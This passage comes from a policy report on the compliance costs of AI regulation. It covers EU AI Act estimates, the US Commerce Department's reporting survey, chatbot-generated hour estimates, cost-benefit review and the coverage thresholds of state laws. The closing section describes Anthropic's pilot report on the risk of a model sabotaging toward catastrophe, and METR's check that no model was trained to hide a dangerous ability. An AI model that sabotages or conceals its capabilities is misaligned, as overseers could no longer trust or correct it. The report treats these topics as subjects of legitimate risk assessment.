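Mueller's €31 billion appears to rest on the same reading. Renda and colleagues' higher forecast of AI investment in the EU between 2021 and 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. This result requires applying the rules to every AI system and assuming that no company already meets any requirement. The study's own figures for those five years, which cover 10% of systems and deduct existing practice, are €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification. Mueller's total is about seven times the second figure. He told ITIF that the debate rested on what fraction of AI systems would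 count as high-risk, but the deduction for existing practice also matters.

Later academic papers repeated the percentage more cautiously but still omitted its main condition, that the company is starting from nothing. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, write that the Act is expected to add "as much as 17%" to the development costs of affected AI projects. "As much as" and "affected" preserve some of the original meaning, but they leave out the condition, even though the CEPS article they cite for the figure explains it. They also write that compliance could cost €400,000 for some AI "systems and models", which extends a figure for a medical device company to models in general. One of their two references for that amount is the EU's 2017 medical devices regulation, which cannot contain an estimate for a law proposed in 2021.

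Yew and colleagues present high compliance costs as the reason companies might look for loopholes. A company that already does half the required work has less reason to do so than the 17% suggests.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) says that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, again citing the CEPS article. This drops the restriction to high-risk systems and changes the denominator from development costs to total expense. An extra 17.22% on top of development costs is 14.7% of the new total. The difference is small, but Marino and Lane use the percentage to help argue that companies will have to automate compliance, and they add that laws in several countries would push it higher. Bill Marino is an author of both papers, and both cite CEPS for the 17%, so they provide no independent support for it.

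A figure of €31 billion was still circulating in March 2026, when it appeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls in the article for lighter rules for companies that make advanced machines and medical devices. Those companies are much more like the one Cobbaert described than like a frontier developer, so even an accurate estimate of their costs would not update The Future Society's figures.

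## American estimates: staff hours, chatbot simulations and cost-benefit tests

American agencies estimate the cost of paperwork much as Renda and colleagues did for the European rules, by multiplying hours by wages. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that a reporting survey for frontier AI developers would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, or about $500,000 at a lawyer's average wage. But developers would only have had to report what they were doing, and the rule behind the survey never became final. A federal safety case rule would cost far more, so its supporters would also have to argue that it prevented enough harm to justify the cost.

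### Hours, wages and numbers of companies

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from the president's budget office before it collects information from companies, and it has to estimate how much of their time this will take. The usual calculation is:

annual cost = companies × responses per company × hours per response × hourly wage

California, for example, multiplied staff hours by wages to estimate the cost of one of its privacy rules, which requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information. Rinehart (2025) sets out the figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists assumed each business would need 120 hours in the first year. They averaged the wages of office staff, compliance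 officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law the rule would affect. The total would be $89 million if it affected a quarter of them and $354 million if it affected all of them.

Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, so the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. The total can therefore change about tenfold even if the hours stay the same, and businesses without their own specialists pay the higher rate.

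### The Commerce Department's survey

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report quarterly on their most powerful AI models (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have covered any American company that planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. Each quarter, the company would have emailed BIS about its plans, then had 30 days to answer BIS's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. BIS wanted to know how companies protected their training runs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who owned the weights, and what red-teamers had found.

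BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and the number of companies at "between zero and 15". It gave no hours per company, no wage and no dollar total. It planned to run the survey under its existing approval for industrial surveys, and judged that the extra hours did not require new cost estimates.

Rinehart divided the 5,000 hours by 15 to get 333 hours per company, or about 83 for each quarterly report. With five companies, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each. In January 2024, BIS had already sent a mandatory one-off survey to companies it believed were developing such models. It could have gotten better evidence by asking them how long their answers took, but the notice includes no such figure.

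The survey would have required much less than a safety case. Bullock (2024) wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that developers would have to do little more than send "an e-mail or two" every few months. That seems to understate the work of answering the questions, and Bullock notes that BIS could have added topics to its list, which makes the hours hard to predict. Still, a company that had never red-teamed its model could presumably have said so. The survey would have imposed documentation and some review costs, but it would not have required new safeguards or made any model's release wait for approval. The 5,000 hours are therefore best read as a rough lower limit for the documentation part of a safety case rule.

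Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. At a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, even her lower figure would pay for about 5,700 hours, more than BIS expected from the whole industry. But Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is not a frontier developer.

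According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of every quarter and for more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting as such. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that the rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately because they do not fit the usual models of ownership. Such projects may also have no compliance staff.

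Nobody had the chance to check these figures. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old order that conflicted with the new policy. The AI policy database AGORA lists the rule only as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

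### Three chatbots as compliance officers

Official estimates of hours have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. Rinehart reports that 76 did not convert hours into dollars, that one was too low by as much as $270 million, and that another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

To see whether chatbots could do better, he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to the BIS survey or to one of two California privacy rules. He asked each to estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. One of the California rules was the risk assessment, and the other requires businesses to tell consumers when software makes significant decisions about them, such as whether to offer a loan, and to let them opt out.

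| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| BIS survey, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart's conclusion that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources holds for the later years of the California rules, but ChatGPT's first-year figures were lower than the official ones for the BIS survey and for automated decisions. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* returns to the exercise and makes a more modest claim, that the chatbots often gave figures similar to the official ones but predicted higher costs in later years.

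The comparison for the BIS survey is especially weak because the figure of 333 hours per company is Rinehart's and assumes 15 companies. With five companies, the official estimate would be 1,000 hours each, so Claude's estimate of 1,140 would look about right and the other two chatbots' estimates would look far too low.

Even if all three chatbots had given the same number, their agreement would not have validated it. Companies train these models on much of the same public text, including earlier official estimates and industry complaints about them, so the models are likely to share mistakes. The highest and lowest European percentages also shared a source. Rinehart also gave all three chatbots the role of a compliance officer, whose job is to list tasks, and a longer list produces a higher total whether or not a real company would do each task separately.

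More importantly, the chatbots' estimates were not based on observing a company comply with any of these rules. Estimating incremental cost requires information about what the company already does. The chatbots' answers did mention that a company's size and existing legal staff would affect the hours, but this is plausible of companies in general and gives no information about a particular developer.

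Rinehart took the idea partly from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people based on interviews, then measured how well each simulation reproduced the person's attitudes. Rinehart's exercise had no interviews and nothing to check the answers against. Researchers could run a better test by asking chatbots to estimate the costs of rules whose actual costs a government has checked, as Britain did for offshore safety cases. The government's findings would have to be published after the models were trained. Rinehart calls the estimates from the exercise "heroic" and fairly describes them as a gut check. They might also help an agency notice tasks it had forgotten.

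AEI's later article applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year. New York has since narrowed the act's coverage and reduced its penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the estimate applies to an earlier version.

### What the hours cost

The disagreement over the BIS survey looks smaller in dollars. The table combines Rinehart's 333 hours and Claude's 1,140 with three of the hourly rates he discusses:

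| Cost per company in the first year | 333 hours | 1,140 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average of office, compliance and legal staff, $56.40 | $18,800 | $64,300 |
| Lawyer, $100.61 | $33,500 | $114,700 |
| Software engineer at market rate, $395 | $131,500 | $450,300 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, but it is less than 0.05% of $1 billion, the yearly research spending that would bring a developer under Anthropic's proposed law. The dispute over hours hardly affects whether a company of that size can afford the survey.

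A safety case rule, by contrast, would cost seven companies like the invented Developer A and three like Developer B a total of $97 million a year, most of it for closing gaps and for delay. An estimate that multiplied paperwork hours by wages would leave out nearly all of that cost.

### How cost-benefit review could block or change a rule

Federal agencies normally send their important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office. OIRA checks the agency's analysis of costs and benefits, consults the rest of the government and negotiates changes. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes comments and sends the final version back for another review. In 2024, rules with an effect of more than about $200 million in any one year required the fullest analysis. A safety case rule could cost less and still get a review, since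 the BIS survey counted as a "significant" rule despite its small cost.

The analysis is supposed to count costs to the whole country, which can be larger or smaller than the costs to developers. If a rule delayed a useful model by two months, the agency should include what users lost by waiting. But if customers bought a rival's model instead, most of the developer's lost sales would go to the rival, and the country would lose much less than the developer did.

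OIRA rarely rejects rules outright. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, found that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. Missing numbers don't usually block a rule either. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 rules with large economic effects from 2015 to 2018, and only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits.

OIRA would be more likely to make the rule milder. An agency that wanted its approval could require safety cases for fewer models, accept one case for several similar models, or let a developer release a model while the regulator was reading the case, as HSE let offshore platforms keep producing. Each change would lower the cost, but some might also remove much of the benefit.

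After the rule became final, a developer could challenge it in court as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges usually accept an agency's economic choices if the agency explains them. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulator's data-collection rule even though the regulator had not quantified the rule's value in preventing crises. The court wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, has argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits.

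Those precedents are encouraging for a safety case rule, but legal authority could be a bigger obstacle than economics. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Bullock thought the Defense Production Act plainly allowed BIS to collect information. It is much less obvious that the same power would let an agency block a model's release. If Congress passed a law requiring safety cases, the agency would have firmer authority, and OIRA could influence the details but not discard the requirement.

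The president's views also matter, because OIRA works for the president. In 2001, under George W. Bush, OIRA returned 14 rules with public letters explaining what was wrong, which it had not done under Bill Clinton. In his first term, Donald Trump capped the total cost of new rules. Under such a cap, an expensive rule can fail even if its benefits far exceed its cost. The BIS survey ran into trouble because a new president revoked the order behind it, not because anyone showed that it cost too much. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), federal governance of AI was "executive and voluntary" by October 2026, with binding rules coming from the states and sector regulators. A federal safety case rule would probably fail for lack of political support before OIRA reviewed its cost-benefit analysis.

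### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can still calculate how large they would have to be to justify its costs, as Deloitte did for Victoria's chemical sites. Sunstein recommends the same approach for rare disasters such as financial crises.

For a disaster that might happen in any year, the expected benefit of a rule is the fall in the annual probability multiplied by the size of the harm. The rule breaks even when that benefit equals its annual cost:

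needed fall in annual probability = annual cost ÷ size of the harm

If a safety case rule costs $100 million a year, about as much as the ten hypothetical developers would pay, it has to lower the annual probability of a $1 billion disaster by 10 percentage points to break even. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is enough.

These figures look simple because they leave out how likely the disaster was to begin with. A rule cannot remove more risk than there is. The last two columns of the table give the annual probability the disaster would need to have without the rule, depending on how much of the risk the rule removes:

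| Size of the harm | Needed fall (percentage points) | Starting probability if the rule removes half the risk | Starting probability if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

A rule that cut the risk of a $1 billion disaster by a tenth would therefore break even only if the disaster were certain to happen every year without the rule.

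Nobody knows the starting probability for AI. Chemical plants and oil platforms have accident records, but there has been no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If a critic puts the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster at one in 2,000, even a rule that eliminated the risk would be worth only $50 million a year, half its $100 million annual cost. If a supporter puts the chance at 1%, the rule would break even by removing only a tenth of the risk. Break-even analysis shows that they disagree about the probability, but it cannot determine whose estimate is right.

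The share of risk a safety case would remove is just as uncertain, because there is so little evidence from older industries. An AI rule would also have little effect on developers it doesn't cover. If they accounted for half the risk, even a requirement that worked perfectly would remove only the other half.

The size of the harm is also open to dispute, partly because it depends on the value of a life. At an illustrative $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would do $10 billion of harm, excluding property damage, and the rule would have to reduce the probability of disaster by one percentage point to justify its cost. Some people also worry that AI could cause human extinction. Eight billion deaths at the same value would lower the required reduction to about one in 800 million. Almost any rule would then pass the test, including a useless one, because nobody could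 tell such a small reduction from none.

The cost is also uncertain. If delay raised it from $100 million to $500 million a year, the reduction in risk needed to justify it would be five times as large in every case.

A rule that breaks even is also not necessarily the best choice. Suppose a safety case requirement costs $100 million a year and just covers that cost by lowering the annual probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose a simpler rule, which only required developers to run certain tests and report the results, would cost $20 million and lower the probability by 0.08 points. The simpler rule would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year. Replacing it with the full safety case would cost another $80 million and prevent only $20 million more.

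## Which developers the laws cover and which get lighter duties

Legislators have chosen which developers to cover mainly by how much computing they use and how much money they make. Both tests spare companies that could not afford to comply. Neither measures how well a company manages risk, although experience in older industries suggests that risk management strongly affects the cost of compliance.

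None of the five rules in the table requires a developer to get a safety case accepted before release. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it must justify to a regulator why a model's risk is acceptable. The American state laws require large developers to publish how they manage risk, but not to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

| Rule | Threshold for the main duties | Closest duty to a safety case | Status in December 2026 |
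|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations | Report justifying why the risk is acceptable | Act in force; signing the code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Much the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
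| Illinois SB 315 | A computing threshold and $500 million in revenue | Framework, risk assessments and a yearly compliance audit | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Very large models, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Safety plan and regular outside evaluation | Private draft, not law |

### The EU's model report

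The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold because of their capabilities, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the American think tank Third Way. The Commission can consider factors such as test results, training cost and the number of business users.

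Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act, although signing it is not conclusive proof. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires them to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers define measurable levels of capability, add a safety margin and explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable. They may release the model only if they conclude that the risks are acceptable.

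Before release, the company records this reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The company must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and state what foreseeable changes would invalidate it. The supporting evidence includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

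The Model Report required by the code covers the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues described: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The code doesn't require a formal structure linking each claim to its evidence, so a company could still hide a weak step in its argument in a long report. But a developer that had written a good Model Report would have little left to do if a law later required a safety case.

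The larger difference is that an offshore operator cannot run a new installation until the regulator accepts its safety case, while an AI company can release a model without anyone accepting its report. The company gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version containing the justification. The code therefore adds the costs of documentation and closing gaps but very little delay. Under the code, companies are expected to test thoroughly, and at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases, but they can do much of this testing before the model is ready for sale.

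A company must also revise the report when something materially undermines the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the revision before release. For each of its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act against a bad justification, but usually only after the model is in use.

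The Act also largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The lawyer Stijn Huijts pointed out in September 2026 that incidents during research and testing before a product launch may fall outside the rules. A developer could run a very capable model in its laboratory for months before it had to give the AI Office a justification.

### Lighter routes in the EU

The code has lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies, and for "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger. These companies can give less detail in the Model Report where their size requires it. They can also have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

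But small companies must still test their models to a state-of-the-art standard, apply a safety margin and hold back any model whose risk is unacceptable. They also need qualified evaluators, and the code's examples of qualifications include a PhD or three years of relevant work. The relief lowers the cost of documentation and management but does little to reduce the cost of closing gaps, which is probably the largest cost for a small developer without its own testers. This is sensible if the aim is to keep dangerous models off the market, but it gives less financial help than "simplified ways of compliance" suggests.

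Company size is also an imperfect guide to which developers need lighter duties. Under the EU's usual definition, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million. An AI laboratory with 200 employees, no sales and a billion euros from investors would qualify, provided that no larger company owned too much of it. It could shorten its report even though it could easily pay for a full one.

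Relief can also depend on the model. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. To do so, it must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other change that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip outside evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for all its risks, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer must still explain in the Model Report why the comparison is valid, and if the earlier model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or complete the work it skipped. The clause avoids the kind of repetition that the drilling manager objected to when writing separate safety cases for identical rigs. It does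 not reduce the work for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the clause as one of the features that keep the code focused on the frontier.

Established developers benefit most, because they have earlier models to compare with. A newcomer could use another company's model only if it had enough information about that model, including its weights, to assess it fully. This favours companies that have already done the assessment work, which is reasonable. However, a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison without having been assessed under the code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer with old models and poor records could therefore benefit too.

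### The American laws

California's SB 1047 would have covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required them to adopt safety protocols, hire auditors and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The state then passed a much milder law, SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of companies under common control.

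California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California goes further than the EU by also requiring them to send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

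Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must still report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

California requires much less than a safety case. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. They must describe their capability thresholds, but they don't have to show that a model below those thresholds is safe. The governor's expert working group had written that openness about safety cases would clarify how developers justify their decisions, but the law does not require developers to write safety cases. Legislators also removed independent audits from the bill, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million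 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, but the final version copies California's two tiers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework. As in California, the law does not require a safety case. The duties could become stricter because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act.

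Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and requires frameworks, regular risk assessments and reports before release, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It also requires developers to hire independent auditors every year. Tam says these audits start in 2028, so they are a future cost. The auditors will check compliance with the law, but a company could comply fully and still have a weak argument for releasing its model. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the auditors of military safety cases.

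Anthropic's draft federal bill would involve outsiders more closely. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts. But the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, which a safety case places on the developer, so the bill would add review costs but probably little delay. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which might save developers some of the cost of complying with several similar rules.

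### Ability to pay and ability to manage risk

Thresholds make sense because much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. The $23 million bill for the hypothetical Developer B would take 46% of a company's revenue if its sales were $50 million. The European estimates also implied a heavier relative burden on smaller projects. California's legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems without, in the words of the statute, "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A narrow law also lets a regulator with few specialists concentrate on a few companies.

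But the thresholds treat companies very differently depending on where their money comes from. Here are four invented developers. Each sells its model in Europe, and the first three have trained models with more than 10^26 operations:

| Invented developer | EU systemic-risk duties | California's main duties | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company: $2 billion in AI revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
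| Investor-funded laboratory: $20 million in revenue, $1.5 billion in AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large retailer: $50 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, $400 million in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small laboratory: $50 million in revenue, a model with 5×10^25 operations | Yes, perhaps with a shorter report | No | No |

The investor-funded laboratory can afford a safety case, but in California it would publish only the basic facts because it has little revenue. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. The retailer would fall below Anthropic's thresholds, though, because they count only revenue from AI, whereas California counts all revenue. This seems a poor exemption, because a rich company that is new to AI may well have little experience of managing its risks. A law could close both gaps by covering any company that met either California's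 revenue test or Anthropic's research spending test.

Whether a developer tests its models doesn't affect any of the answers in the table. A safety case requirement should especially cover a rich developer with weak practices, since it can pay and has the most to improve. Whether it improves depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53, it could comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. Its costs would then be nearly as low as a well-run developer's, because the law would not have made it improve its practices. The EU's code requires state-of-the-art testing and a justification, so the same company would have to spend much more. The prediction by Buhl and colleagues that weak developers pay more therefore applies mainly to rules that come close to requiring a safety case.

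Exemptions for small developers can also leave out a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. The EU can respond more quickly by designating the model, provided that someone notices the danger. If a company with $50 million in revenue had built a model that could help to kill thousands of people, the cost of compliance would be a poor reason to let it release the model without a safety argument.

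Legislators have a good reason not to base the threshold on risk management maturity, because nobody has a reliable measure of it. In its yearly recommendations on the definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well. A maturity threshold would require an assessment before anyone knew whether the law applied, and a company might present itself as competent just to get lighter duties. It seems better to use revenue to decide who must comply and let the regulator vary its scrutiny according to what it finds, as Victoria did when it gave shorter licences to operators whose safety systems it doubted.

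### Regulating companies instead of models

All the American rules above combine a test of the model with a test of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball, a policy researcher who joined the White House before the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue that the company should matter more. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to do so this year. The figure is an illustration, and they do not say how strict the duties should be.

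Some argue that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to work on a question, and this extra computation happens after training. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly warns that such methods could undermine rules based on training scale. This evidence favours a company-based test over a model-based one, but it doesn't show that small companies are dangerous, since o1-mini came from one of the largest developers.

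A fixed computing threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computation as those of 2023. If GPT-4 took 2×10^25 operations, such a model would take about 2×10^27, which is 20 times California's threshold and 200 times the EU's. Lawmakers or regulators therefore have to keep raising the threshold. The Commission can raise the EU's itself, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, whereas SB 53 provides only for a yearly reassessment.

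Some risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger, or a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so it makes sense to approve each one separately.

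Compliance costs depend partly on what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Requiring a new report for every adjustment would make documentation enormously expensive, but a looser definition might miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that companies report at regular intervals on everything they are training or using, and also before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

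This would work well for a safety framework but would help less with safety cases, because each safety case covers a single system. A company could reuse the chapters on its security and management, as large offshore operators did, but it would still have to decide when a change to a model invalidated the rest. The words "large gain" and "serious risk" would cause many of the same disputes as the word "new".

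One objection is that a company could avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries, and SB 53 already combines the revenue of companies under common control, but it is less convincing for how a company classifies its spending. A company that spends about $1 billion could argue that some of its engineers work on products rather than research, or that some of its chips mainly serve customers. A regulator would then have to sort out mixed spending, as the North Sea researchers did. Only companies near the threshold could gain from this, because one that spends $10 billion cannot plausibly reclassify nine-tenths of it.

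Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to many smaller companies. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones. Their proposal would therefore be worse than the AI Act at covering dangerous models from smaller developers, unless a separate rule covered those models.

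### The jump at the threshold

A threshold can also make a small amount of growth very expensive. Suppose a full safety case requirement applied above $500 million in revenue, and Developer B grew from $499 million to $501 million. Its added cost would rise from nothing to $23 million. If it kept 20 cents of profit from each additional dollar of sales, it would need another $115 million in revenue to recover that. Developer A would need only $20 million. The added cost is nearly six times as large for Developer B, whose weak risk management gives it the strongest reason to stay just below the threshold.

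The actual jump in California is much smaller, because large developers there have to publish and follow a framework rather than write a safety case. A fast-growing developer is also unlikely to limit its sales for long to avoid a cost of a few per cent. The incentive to do so would matter more for a company that expected to stay near the threshold for years.

California bases a developer's duties on its revenue in the previous year, which gives growing companies time to prepare for heavier duties but also delays those duties. A frontier developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would keep its lighter duties until January 2028. If it released a model every quarter, it could release four models before then without publishing summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would avoid this delay by counting planned spending,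 but a company that suddenly raised a large sum would then have much less time to hire risk specialists.

More tiers would make each increase in duties smaller, as with the graded levies for New Zealand's chemical plants. A developer might have to publish its test results at $100 million in revenue, hire outside evaluators at $300 million and write a full safety case at $500 million. Each tier would also give companies another threshold to dispute, and a mid-sized developer with a dangerous model would still be years away from having to justify releasing it.

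## What Anthropic and OpenAI have spent on risk reports and safety cases

Almost any threshold a legislator chose for requiring safety cases would cover Anthropic and OpenAI. Both already write similar documents, although no law requires a safety case by name. Neither company appears to have published what these documents cost, but they have disclosed how many people worked on some of them and how long several reviews and pauses lasted. Based on these disclosures, the writing probably costs a few million dollars, which is little for companies of this size. Holding back a model can cost far more.

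### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain capability threshold. In it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. No model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic wrote a trial version to find out what the work involved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible".

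They chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. A risk report is easier to write than a full safety case because the company doesn't have to defend a definition of "safe enough" and can't fail to meet one.

Four people wrote the report and two colleagues reviewed it. If all six had worked on it full-time for half a year, at $500,000 a year each, it would have cost $1.5 million. This is a guess, and probably too high for the writing alone. It excludes the researchers who ran the tests, but Anthropic had already run many of those tests for the model's system card, so their cost belongs in the baseline. In this respect Anthropic resembles the hypothetical Developer A, which pays mainly to turn existing evidence into an argument.

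METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report from outside. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is 22 pages and describes the process in detail, but does not state a fee or the hours spent. The official review began on 20 August 2025, and METR received the last draft 67 days later. METR's staff read unredacted drafts and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. They then asked for more detail on five subjects. They also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time they published.

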